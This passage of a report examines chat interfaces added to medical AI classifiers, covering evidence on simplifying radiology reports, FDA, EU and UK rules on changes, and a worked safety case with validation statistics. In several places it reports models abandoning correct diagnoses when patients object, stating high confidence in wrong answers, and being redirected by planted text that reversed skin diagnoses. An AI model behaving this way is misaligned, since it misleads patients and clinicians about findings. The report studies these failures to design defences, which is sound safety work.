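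These models were challenged on their own answers, not on a classifier's result. A language model might be less likely to abandon a result from a validated device, or it might abandon it just as easily, since it can't repeat the measurement. A stored classifier result helps here, as it does against planted text. If the screen keeps showing "pneumothorax: positive" beside the chat, a patient who talks the model out of the finding will still see that the chat contradicts the classifier.

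### Plain-language radiology reports

A language interface probably has the best chance of helping when it rewrites a radiologist's report for patients. A radiologist has already interpreted the scan, the original text stays available for checking, and the model doesn't have to hold a conversation. Patients also need the help, since many can now open their reports online but the reports are written for other doctors.

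*Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies covering 12,922 rewritten reports. Patients and other lay readers rated their understanding of the original reports at 2.16 out of 5 on average, and of the rewritten versions at 4.04. Clinicians rated the accuracy of the rewritten reports at 4.45 out of 5. Rewriting lowered the reading level required for CT reports by about six school grades.

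Across 13 of the studies, about 7.2% of the rewritten reports contained an error. The figure for clinically significant errors was 0.9%, but it comes from only two studies. At those rates, a hospital that sent out 100,000 rewritten reports a year would send about 7,200 with errors, including about 900 with clinically significant ones. Some patients would also misunderstand the original reports, so the errors should be compared with the harm from those misunderstandings, which these ratings don't measure. Patients may also feel that a report is clear without understanding it correctly, a difference the loan experiment showed.

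Accuracy depends on the tool. *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool* describes Rads-Lit, which rewrites findings for a fifth-grade reader, about ten years old. Two radiologists judged its output accurate 85% of the time.

In a German trial, researchers alternately gave 200 cancer patients either their standard CT report or a version simplified by the language model Llama 3.3, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports—but Errors Are Possible* (2025). Patients given the simplified version had a median reading time of 2 minutes, compared with 7 for the standard report, and reported much better comprehension and less mental effort.

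Radiologists had to review every simplified report in this trial. They found factual errors in 6%, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%, and some of the errors and omissions were severe. The benefit to patients therefore comes from the language model and the radiologist's check together. Unchecked reports might be just as easy to read, but they would pass those mistakes on to people with cancer. The check also takes some of the time that automatic rewriting is supposed to save radiologists.

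Letting patients ask questions about their report reintroduces some of the risks of conversation. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) put 2,000 simulated patient questions to GPT-4o mini, Grok and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another language model scored the answers, and radiologists checked a sample. The answers were accurate 98.1% of the time on the meaning of medical terms, but only 82.3% of the time on the certainty of a diagnosis.

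The models rated their own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for most of the answers with clinically significant errors, including 93.8% of GPT-4o mini's and all of Grok's. A patient whose X-ray scored 0.34 against a threshold of 0.30 would have good reason to ask how certain the result is. The models answered that kind of question less reliably, and their stated confidence would have given the patient little warning of a serious mistake.

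## Whether the original approval still holds: regulators' answers

A company that adds a chat window to a cleared X-ray classifier needs to know whether it can keep selling the product under the existing clearance. Regulators in the US, the EU and the UK approve a product for a stated use. After a change, they mainly ask whether the product has a different purpose and whether it could have become less safe.

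### Comparison with a predicate

FDA described three main routes to the US market in its 2024 discussion text. High-risk devices need premarket approval. Devices of low to moderate risk can use the 510(k) route if a similar product, called the predicate, is already on sale, or the De Novo route if not. More than 96% of AI-enabled devices go through 510(k), according to American Hospital Association figures reported by the trade magazine 24x7.

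In a 510(k) review, the new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. Its technology can differ if the difference does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness and the data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Under FDA's general 510(k) guidance, a question is different if it did not apply to the predicate and concerns a significant risk.

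For example, a new X-ray classifier may use a larger neural network than its predicate, but reviewers can still compare how many collapsed lungs each one misses. A chat that explains the classifier's flag raises a question that doesn't apply to a coloured flag: whether the explanation will still match the result after a patient objects three times.

If FDA finds that the questions are different, the company can't rely on that predicate and will usually have to file a De Novo request. This takes longer, but a successful request creates a new type of device with its own required controls, and later products can use it as a predicate.

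Similar rules apply when a company changes its own cleared device. The company needs a new 510(k) for a major change in intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It first decides for itself whether a change meets these criteria, and keeps a record that FDA can inspect. It might argue that a chat window that only repeats the stored result to the same radiologists doesn't need a new 510(k). That argument would be hard to make for a chat that gives patients the result, and harder still for a VLM that replaces the classifier.

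The intended use can also change without the company meaning it to. FDA gave the example of an app that looks up known interactions between a herb and a drug. The agency would normally leave such an app alone because its risk is low. But a generative version sold for the same purpose might tell a patient to take a different combination, which would be treatment advice that FDA does regulate.

### The 2024 text and the UpDoc clearance

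In the 2024 text, FDA applied the predicate test to a generative AI device with the same intended use as a non-generative predicate. It wrote that the new device would likely be found to have different technology that raises "different questions of safety and effectiveness." A year later, FDA cleared the UpDoc insulin app by comparison with d-Nav, which has no conversational interface.

The two are legally compatible, because FDA stated that the 2024 text was for discussion only and used the word "likely", which allows exceptions. It is harder to say whether the reasoning behind them is consistent.

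One possible explanation is that FDA didn't regard UpDoc as a generative device in the sense of the 2024 text, which covers devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality." A fixed algorithm calculates UpDoc's doses, so reviewers may have treated the conversation as another way to enter data. This would explain why the published FDA documents never mention a language model. It also fits what the trade publication MedTech Dive said after August 2026, that no medical device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". However, MedTech Dive may have overlooked UpDoc.

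Another explanation is that, for reviewers, both products raised the same question of whether the correct glucose reading reaches the calculator. People also mistype numbers on keypads. On this view, speech recognition changes the likely error rate but not the kind of question, which test data can answer. FDA had also suggested in 2024 that controlling a generative device's inputs and outputs could make existing test methods usable.

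This second explanation is reasonable for software that only collects inputs for a fixed calculation. It is less convincing if the software, unlike a keypad, has to interpret an ambiguous sentence. It would not cover a language model that writes its own explanation of a scan or chooses which classifier to run.

UpDoc's clearance may still make later ones easier to get. The product is now on the market, so another company can name it as a predicate. Questions about conversational data entry would then apply to the predicate too, so they would no longer count as different questions. If later products each used the previous one as a predicate, each comparison might be defensible, even if nobody published a comparison between the last product and the original keypad.

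### The 2026 discussion paper and its risk grid

On August 18, 2026, FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance or policy, and neither companies nor FDA can treat it as an enforceable rule. FDA stated that the paper does not communicate even proposed expectations for future submissions, and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

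*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) starts with a grid for rating the risk of each generative function. One axis is what the function does, with four levels: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking with a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the examples on the grid. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the software only gives information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

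A disclaimer doesn't lower the rating, because a chatbot's answer that directs someone to act is just as directive with "talk to your doctor" added. Functions for patients may rate higher than the same functions for clinicians, because patients often can't check the answer. FDA would also consider how a realistic conversation develops, since a chat can begin with general information and end with an instruction.

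The same classifier and language model could therefore rank low on the grid when used to explain a flag to a radiologist and high when used to tell a patient at home that the lung is fine.

The paper lists adjusting long-acting insulin, which is what UpDoc does, among its high-risk examples. FDA cleared UpDoc without clinical testing, so it isn't obvious how much evidence a similar product would need under the grid. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies this as a general gap, noting that FDA did not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device, or which functions count as devices at all.

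### Testing the final product

The FDA proposal most relevant to a classifier with a language interface is to evaluate "the final user-facing device" as the company intends to deploy it, "not the foundation model standing alone or other isolated subcomponent" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers adapt for many products. A classifier inside a larger system is also a subcomponent, so its original test results would not be enough on their own.

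FDA compares its approach to how doctors qualify, by passing standard examinations and then working under supervision. The equivalent of the examination is benchmarking, or running the finished product through many prepared test cases without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and FDA would choose among them according to the product's use and risk. The last column of the table below matches each element with an example from earlier sections.

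| Element | What testers would look for | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | Late, missing or unnecessary escalation | Opposite advice for two similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage |
| Staying within scope | Prompt injection, gradual drift, excessive refusals | A planted word that reversed skin diagnoses |
| Calibration and deferral | False confidence | High confidence in wrong answers about X-ray reports |
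| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Errors about guidelines, drug interactions or special groups | A shortened nodule description that changed the follow-up advice |
| Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, premature conclusions | Incomplete first messages in 16 of 30 conversations |
| Numbers and measurements | Wrong doses, units or implausible values | A glucose reading of 65 recorded as 165 |
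| Communication | Unclear or coercive language, over-reliance | Loan assessors who gave up right answers |
| Robustness | Changes across repeats, rewordings and long chats | Diagnoses abandoned when a patient objected |
| Performance in subgroups | Differences by demographics, accent or literacy | Voice agents that misheard some callers more often |
| Agent skills | Poor planning, unnoticed tool errors, missing human checks | Brain-scan agents that repeated skull removal |

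These cover most of the failures that researchers have found in such systems, but none of the ten is a direct comparison of the product with and without its language layer. A system could pass every element and still deliver fewer of the classifier's correct findings than the old display did.

Benchmarks can miss problems that appear only with real users, so FDA also describes five kinds of clinical confirmation, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

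1. **Retrospective evaluation:** the company runs the product on stored inputs from real patients.
2. **Shadow deployment:** the product runs in a working clinic, but its answers are recorded and kept out of patient care.
3. **Standardized patients:** trained actors use the product while playing set cases.
4. **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge the product's output on real cases.
5. **Prospective study:** the company follows new patients, sometimes in a randomized trial.

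Shadow deployment, in which patients don't receive the chat's statements, could show whether those statements match the classifier's results on a hospital's own scans, but not whether patients would act on them correctly. The FDA notes that not every product would need a prospective study.

Open-ended answers often have no single correct version, so FDA suggests comparing a product with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Depending on the intended use, the comparison could test the product alone or a clinician working with it. Comparison with clinicians is a sensible standard for a product that does a clinician's job. But if a hospital already owns a validated classifier, a new system could pass the median-clinician test and still be less accurate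 than the classifier it replaces.

Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for verification and validation, which device makers already perform. Her more basic criticism is that the paper doesn't discuss how to write requirements for software whose answers vary. She says pass marks should come from the requirements a company sets when it designs a product.

### Updates to another company's model

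Under existing FDA guidance on off-the-shelf software, a device maker that builds on another company's language model remains responsible for safety, even though it has given up control of the model. As of November 2024, FDA had not authorized any AI device that keeps learning after release, and it warned that an "unlocked" third-party model would raise significant new questions.

The 2026 paper raises the question of how device makers can detect and respond to outside updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. After an update, a company could repeat the original benchmarks and compare the scores. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) like UpDoc's could set the tests and pass marks in advance. Innolitics advises companies to negotiate fixed model versions and advance notice of changes.

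FDA also suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which a model developer would describe its model's structure, training data and known failures in healthcare, and promise to give notice of updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own submissions. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). FDA acknowledges that model developers may have little incentive to take part.

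The paper contains no separate regime for agents that plan several steps and use tools. Some of these agents, such as those that only handle documentation, may not be medical devices. FDA asks whether the ones that are devices need additional tests and oversight, such as a human check before an irreversible action.

### Arguments in the public comments

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* put the number of submissions at more than 500. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, as reported by Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

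The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues for flexibility. It supports using the grid to plan tests and manage risk, but does not want a position on the grid to decide whether a company may use a predicate, because existing law already governs this. It also worries that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around categories instead of reducing risk. For example, a company might focus on wording its answers to qualify as "non-directive" if that label let it avoid a clinical study.

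The Chamber also opposes treating every product for patients as higher risk. A tool that prepares someone for next month's appointment differs in risk from one that changes tonight's medicine, even if the same person uses both. The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to claims of general "competency". Evidence from medical images supports testing each task, since VLMs that matched a trained classifier at finding polyps were much worse at identifying their type.

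Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want developers, not doctors, held responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because they believe developers are best equipped to evaluate them. FDA's own account strengthens their argument, because if a device maker has trouble finding out how a rented model was trained or when it changed, a doctor using the finished product has even less chance. The doctor also can't rerun thousands of test cases before each clinic.

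However, hospitals have information that developers lack, such as how common a disease is among their patients and which scanners they use. A developer could be responsible for testing the product while the hospital supplies local data and reports problems. The AMA, the largest US doctors' association, has also called for oversight based on risk.

The most consequential dispute is over how much evidence a company needs before launch. FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty then in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeating benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real output, and watching for declining performance. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would benefit from lighter requirements, argues strongly for this trade. A study before launch tests one version of a model on one population, months before most patients use it, while monitoring covers later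 versions and patients and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics proposes rerunning a test set every night so that an unannounced change to a rented model would be detected by morning.

Hospitals, and not only developers, have made a related argument. The American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member hospitals and other care providers, commented on an earlier FDA request (AHA, 2025). According to 24x7, its letter suggested that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance.

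The argument is right about rare errors. If a chat reverses one classifier result in every 1,000, a test with 300 cases has about a 74% chance of containing no reversals, so even a careful study could miss the problem. In 100,000 real conversations there would be about 100 reversals. If clinicians reviewed a random 1,000 of those conversations, after patients had already received the wrong answers, they would expect to find only one reversal and would have a 37% chance of finding none.

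Monitoring works much better when software can check every output. A program can compare a chat with the classifier's stored result, but it often can't detect a misheard glucose reading. Relying on monitoring is therefore more reasonable for an interface that explains a stored result than for a voice interface whose errors leave no record.

The monitoring proposals also face practical obstacles. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data gathered after launch to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She also thinks the proposals may require new legal powers. Some companies that want less testing before launch may resist more monitoring after it. Healthcare Dive reported that when FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in use, medical groups wanted manufacturers to handle the reporting, while device companies opposed new requirements.

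The disagreement over FDA's existing powers is older than the 2026 paper. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that, after the November 2024 meeting, the device industry group AdvaMed argued that those powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted FDA to update its routes to market.

Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance came years later. In between, FDA set the direction through individual decisions, such as authorizing the first PCCPs in 2020, before Congress had explicitly provided for them. UpDoc's clearance could similarly set the direction for conversational devices.

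### EU and UK rules on changes

If a notified body, which is an independent assessor, has certified a device's technical file, the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer to get that body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. EU guidance on older devices, which manufacturers can still sell under certificates that predate the regulation, lists a changed algorithm and a new format for presenting medical data among significant software changes. A purely cosmetic change to the display is not significant.

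Adding a chat that turns a score into advice is much more than a cosmetic change, because it could affect how the device performs in use even if the classifier stays the same. Offering the chat to patients when the certificate covers only radiologists would also change the device's intended purpose. If another company makes such a change, it can take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

The EU's AI Act adds a second test. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because device law requires a notified body to assess it.

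The Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. A language layer that exposes a classifier's result to planted text could therefore be a substantial modification even if the product's purpose stays the same. A provider can avoid a new assessment for changes it planned and documented in the first one, an arrangement similar to the American PCCP.

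In the version of the Act adopted in 2024, the high-risk requirements apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone this to as late as August 2, 2028, so developers need to check the amended text for the date in force. The duty under device law to obtain approval for changes doesn't depend on either date.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also starts from intended purpose. Since 2023 it has held that a general-purpose language model with no medical claims is unlikely to be a medical device, but one that a developer adapts or directs to a medical purpose is likely to be. A general chatbot would thus fall outside the rules until a company connects it to a classifier and offers it to explain scans.

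Device law in Great Britain still derives from older EU directives. If an approved body has certified a device, the manufacturer must report any substantial changes. But these rules put much medical software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare compliance themselves. A language interface added to one of these products might therefore reach patients without outside review.

### Systems that draft radiology reports

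A system that drafts a whole radiology report is a harder case for these rules than a chat attached to one classifier. The ACR, the US radiologists' professional body, told FDA in 2024 that software that drafts reports from images would probably count as a radiology device. At the time, radiology accounted for over 75% of about 1,000 authorized AI devices, and none was specifically generative. MedTech Dive's more recent statement also gives no sign that FDA has cleared a generative report writer, though it doesn't account for UpDoc.

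Companies may announce that such a product has a breakthrough device designation, which is easy to mistake for clearance. FDA grants the designation to devices that could improve the treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions and that meet further criteria, such as being a breakthrough technology. The company gets more frequent contact with reviewers and priority review, but it must still submit its evidence and obtain authorization before it can sell the device. Innolitics advertises that it secured a designation for a client's heart-trace foundation model in about three months, which is evidence that FDA is interested in the model but not that FDA has found it safe.

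A company would have difficulty finding a predicate for software that drafts reports, because a cleared classifier detects one condition or a fixed list of them, while a draft report can mention almost anything visible in the scan. The American Hospital Association complains that the 510(k) route limits how many uses a company can seek at once. A company could start with a narrower product that only writes about findings from classifiers FDA has already cleared. FDA could then check each sentence against a known result.

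FDA might reduce premarket review for the classifiers themselves. A petition asked it to exempt radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from premarket notification (510(k)), and ACR (2026) submitted comments on the petition in February. Such an exemption would not automatically cover versions with a language interface. Under the standard limits on exemptions for radiology devices, a product still needs a 510(k) if its intended use or fundamental technology differs from that of existing devices of its type. A company that replaced its classifier with a VLM would find it hard to argue that the technology was the same.

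## What a revalidation would have to show: a worked safety case

FDA's benchmarking elements list what to test in a finished product, but a developer still has to argue that passing those tests shows the product is safe. Engineers often do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor, and the offshore oil and rail industries followed after disasters of their own. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this history and two criticisms. Safety cases can become paperwork that does little for safety, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006, and there is little solid evidence that regulating through them works. Two clinical safety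 standards in England's health service still require a safety case and a hazard log, according to *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025). A safety case is useful for a classifier with a chat interface because every claim needs its own evidence, which makes unsupported claims easy to spot.

### AMLAS and ISO 14971

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage method from the University of York for building the safety case of a machine learning component. The team sets the scope, turns the whole system's safety needs into requirements for the model, manages the data, trains the model, verifies it and deploys it. For cancer screening, the second stage might set a minimum true positive rate and a maximum false positive rate. People who didn't develop the model verify it. In the last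 stage, the team tests the model inside the real system, and it repeats that stage whenever it updates the model.

Following AMLAS produces 34 pieces of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system.

The method suits a collapsed-lung detector because it focuses on classifiers trained on labelled examples. But it covers only the machine learning component, so someone must separately identify the whole system's hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* advises developers to identify those hazards first, with clinicians. It also warns that a model that performs very well on average can still be unsafe, because it may fail on rare forms of a disease.

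York has a separate method, SACE, for the system around the model. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE as sitting above AMLAS. Habli and colleagues combine the two methods and add a third argument for general-purpose models. This third argument is the least settled. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) warns that general-purpose models, including those in clinical chat assistants, can go beyond what established methods were built to handle.

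The international standard ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), starts from the whole device and defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The manufacturer identifies hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, estimates and reduces the risks, and keeps collecting information after the product is on sale. The manufacturer must also set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard doesn't specify acceptable levels. Nor does the standard cover decisions about using the device in a particular clinical procedure, some of which only a doctor who knows the patient can make.

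In June 2026, ISO published guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, but excluded devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026). NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky" because many products are hybrids. A detector with a chat is one such hybrid. The guidance fits the detector but not the chat, while ISO 14971 applies to both. The final draft of the guidance tells developers to set a product's acceptance criteria at the start, because test results could otherwise influence them (ISO, 2026). That advice is just as useful for the chat.

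### Seven claims for a collapsed-lung chat

Suppose a hospital has a validated detector for collapsed lungs on adults' frontal chest X-rays, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 96%. It runs on every scan, and a flag appears beside the image when the score reaches 0.30. The developer now adds a chat interface for emergency doctors. A doctor types "Any collapsed lung on the X-ray for bed 4?" and a language model finds the scan, chooses which of several imaging models to run, and writes the answer. This is a tool-calling agent, so its safety case needs the longest list of claims.

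The main hazard is that a doctor sends home a patient whose lung has collapsed. The developer wants to show that patients are at least as safe when doctors use the chat as when they use the flag. The table breaks this into seven claims. The limits are invented, because under ISO 14971 the manufacturer sets them. The last column gives the stopping condition, which is a finding that blocks an answer, prevents the release or switches the chat off.

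| Claim | Test | Comparator | Acceptance limit | Stopping condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The image arrives unaltered | Software compares the detector's input with the archive on every request | Archived scan for that patient and date | Exact match | Any mismatch blocks the answer |
| 2. The right model runs | 3,000 requests with the correct call written down beforehand | That correct call | Wrong or missing calls below 0.1% | No logged detector result, no answer |
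| 3. The chat relays the result faithfully | 3,000 positive and 3,000 negative results, each in its own conversation | The detector's stored result | Reversals below 0.1% for each | A contradiction brings back the plain flag |
| 4. The chat adds nothing outside the validated scope | Clinicians read 3,000 answers from realistic use | A list of permitted statements | Dangerous additions below 0.1% | One dangerous addition prevents release |
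| 5. Users decide at least as well | Doctors judge the same scans both ways | The original flag | Sensitivity and specificity at most 3 points lower | A larger loss that the data can't rule out prevents release |
| 6. The system contains hostile inputs | Outside testers plant text in images, notes and requests | The same cases without planted text | No attack changes or hides the stored result | One success prevents release |
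| 7. Changes trigger retesting | Trial changes to the model, prompt and screen | The last approved version | The system blocks every change until it passes | An undetected change switches the chat off |

The 0.1% limit is based on the number of patients it would affect. If 2% of 100,000 scans show a collapsed lung, the detector finds 1,900 of the 2,000 cases and misses 100. Reversing one positive result in 1,000 would add about 2 missed cases. Because the limits add up, a system that only just met claims 2 and 3 would add about 4. A hospital might accept that in return for faster answers, but it should decide whether to do so before the test.

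Claim 1 is the easiest to support, because software can check that two files are identical. A matching file can still belong to the wrong patient, so the check has to include the patient's identity and the date.

Claim 3 is easy to test because it needs no diagnoses. The test checks whether the chat's answer matches the detector's stored result, so a false alarm from the detector works as well as a true case. At these rates, the detector flags only about 6% of scans, so the developer would need about 52,000 consecutive scans from the archive to find 3,000 flagged ones. The conversations should include both doctors who disagree with the result and scores just above 0.30, where errors seem most likely.

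For claim 4, the permitted statements might include the result, the detector's known limits and a reminder that a radiologist will read the scan. Adding "You can discharge the patient" would be dangerous. The UK regulator MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) shows how common additions can be. The MHRA worked with the maker of TORTUS, which turns consultations into clinical notes. About 39% of real notes showed signs of content outside the tool's intended purpose, and 20% still did with active safeguards. A note is longer and less constrained than an answer about one finding, so the chat should go out of scope much less often, but a disclaimer alone won't prevent it.

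Clinicians could read 3,000 short answers in about 25 hours at 30 seconds each. A language model could sort the answers first, but a project in the MHRA's programme confirmed that automated judging isn't enough by itself.

Claim 6 has to rest on the system's design rather than on an error rate. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, so 3,000 failed attacks are little evidence that the next one will fail. Planted text reversed almost every diagnosis in the skin-image tests, and the developer should assume that some attack will work on the language model here too. If the language model can't alter the stored result and the screen always shows that result, a successful attack can still produce a false sentence, but the user will be able to see the result that contradicts it.

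### Which of the original evidence still counts

The developer doesn't have to start again, because the detector hasn't changed. In AMLAS terms, the developer can keep the evidence about data, training and verification, but needs to revise the scope because the system around the model is different, and to repeat the deployment stage.

| Original evidence | Use in the new case | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
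| The detector's sensitivity and specificity | Reusable | Same images, version, threshold and mix of patients |
| Results for each type of X-ray machine | Reusable | The chat accepts scans only from those machines |
| Security tests of the detector | Partly reusable | The chat opens no new route to the detector |
| List of hazards | A starting point | The developer adds the chat's own hazards |
| Studies of doctors using the flag | Only as a comparator | The doctors and their work are similar |

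A change in the mix of patients is easy to overlook. The old software ran on every scan. If the detector now runs only when a doctor asks, it may mostly receive unclear cases, and its sensitivity on those could be well below 95%. The developer can avoid this by still running the detector on every scan and showing the stored result in the chat. Claim 2 would also be much easier to support, since the language model would no longer control whether the detector runs.

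### Why 3,000 trials

Suppose the chat reverses a share p of results. The chance of no reversals in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If there are no failures in n trials, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failures (2,995 exactly).

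Drug safety researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study planned this way. If none of the 1,250 patients had liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers expected a few cases anyway, so they added comparison groups. A developer who expects a chat interface to make some errors also needs a plan for them.

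One reversal in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound from 0.10% to about 0.16%, and the claim fails. Even a chat with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error. At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A developer can instead plan from the start for about 4,750 trials and allow one error. This supports the same limit and raises the chance of passing at a 0.01% error rate to 92%. The developer can't run 3,000 trials, find an error, fix it and run the same 3,000 again, because those cases have become part of development and the new version needs fresh ones.

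The rule also requires independent trials, so asking about each of 300 scans in ten different ways may not give 3,000 trials, even though it gives 3,000 answers. If the chat mishandles a scan because the scan's score is close to the threshold, it may do so for most of the ten wordings, and the ten answers then give little more information than one.

*GYROval* (2026) gives a formula from survey research for this loss, called the design effect. If ρ is the correlation between answers about the same case and m is the number of answers per case, then:

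Design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent trials they are worth.

| Correlation between the ten answers | Design effect | Worth in independent trials | Upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 1.0% |

A clean test gives no way to estimate ρ, because there are no failures to compare. The cautious choice is to count each scan once and use the extra wordings only to look for faults, not to claim a tighter bound. More complex statistics don't fully solve the problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual error bars are unreliable for small tests and for groups of related questions.

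There is also direct evidence that errors cluster. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 radiology questions and found that most of the clinically serious errors came from a small subset of the questions. A developer who happened to leave out those questions would get a much better result than the product deserved.

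Translating 300 English conversations into Polish doesn't add 300 independent trials to the English total, and neither does paraphrasing them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses one question translated into many languages as an example of related questions.

English results also can't show that the chat works in Polish. If 300 of 3,000 clean trials are in Polish, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% for all users but 1% for Polish speakers. The rule of three applies to each subgroup separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and sex. With two languages and two user groups, such as doctors and nurses, claim 3 would need 3,000 positive and 3,000 negative results for each of four combinations, or 24,000 conversations. Software can run and check most of these, but they have to resemble what each group types. The developer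 could reduce the number by having fixed code write the sentence that states the result, with one approved version in each language.

### Testing doctors with both displays

A chat interface can relay every result correctly and still lead doctors to worse decisions, so Claim 5 needs a non-inferiority study, which tests whether a new method is worse than an old one by more than a set margin.

Each doctor would judge the same scans twice, several weeks apart, once with the flag and once with the chat, in random order. For each scan, the doctor would decide whether to treat the patient for a collapsed lung. The researchers would then calculate sensitivity and specificity from these decisions, not from the detector's output.

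The size of the study depends on how often a doctor's two decisions differ. If they differ on a share d of scans, the margin is δ, and there is no true difference between the displays, the approximate number of scan judgments needed with each display is:

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of passing, with a 2.5% risk of approving a chat that is worse by the full margin. If decisions differ on 10% of scans and the margin is 3 percentage points, the study needs 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.03², or about 870, scans that show a collapsed lung. It needs about as many scans without one to test specificity.

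Judgments by the same doctor are correlated too. If each doctor reads 22 scans showing a collapsed lung and that correlation is 0.05, the design effect is about 2, so the study needs about 80 doctors instead of 40. The analysis also has to allow for several doctors reading the same scan.

A 3-point margin is looser than the other limits. It would permit up to 30 more missed cases per 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, while claim 3 permits one more reversal per 1,000 positive results. A 1-point margin would require nine times as many judgments. A study with doctors can't realistically detect rare relay errors, so the developer needs both kinds of test.

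Another weakness of non-inferiority studies is that careless work makes two methods look alike. If the doctors ignored both the flag and the chat, their readings would not differ and the chat would pass. The study should therefore include some readings without any tool, to confirm that the flag helps these doctors.

The revalidation also needs many scans that the detector got wrong. As in the loan experiment, a chat can lead people to accept more of a classifier's mistakes while overall accuracy hardly changes. A detector with a sensitivity of 95% misses only about one in 20 collapsed lungs, so few scans in an ordinary sample would reveal this problem. The researchers should add more of these missed cases, report them separately and weight the overall result to match ordinary practice.

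### Monitoring and changes after release

Before doctors rely on the chat, the hospital can try it in a shadow deployment, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest. Laboratory tests aren't enough. In the MHRA's report, one TORTUS safeguard greatly reduced out-of-scope content when testers tried to manipulate the tool, but made no significant difference in real use, where doctors weren't trying to manipulate it.

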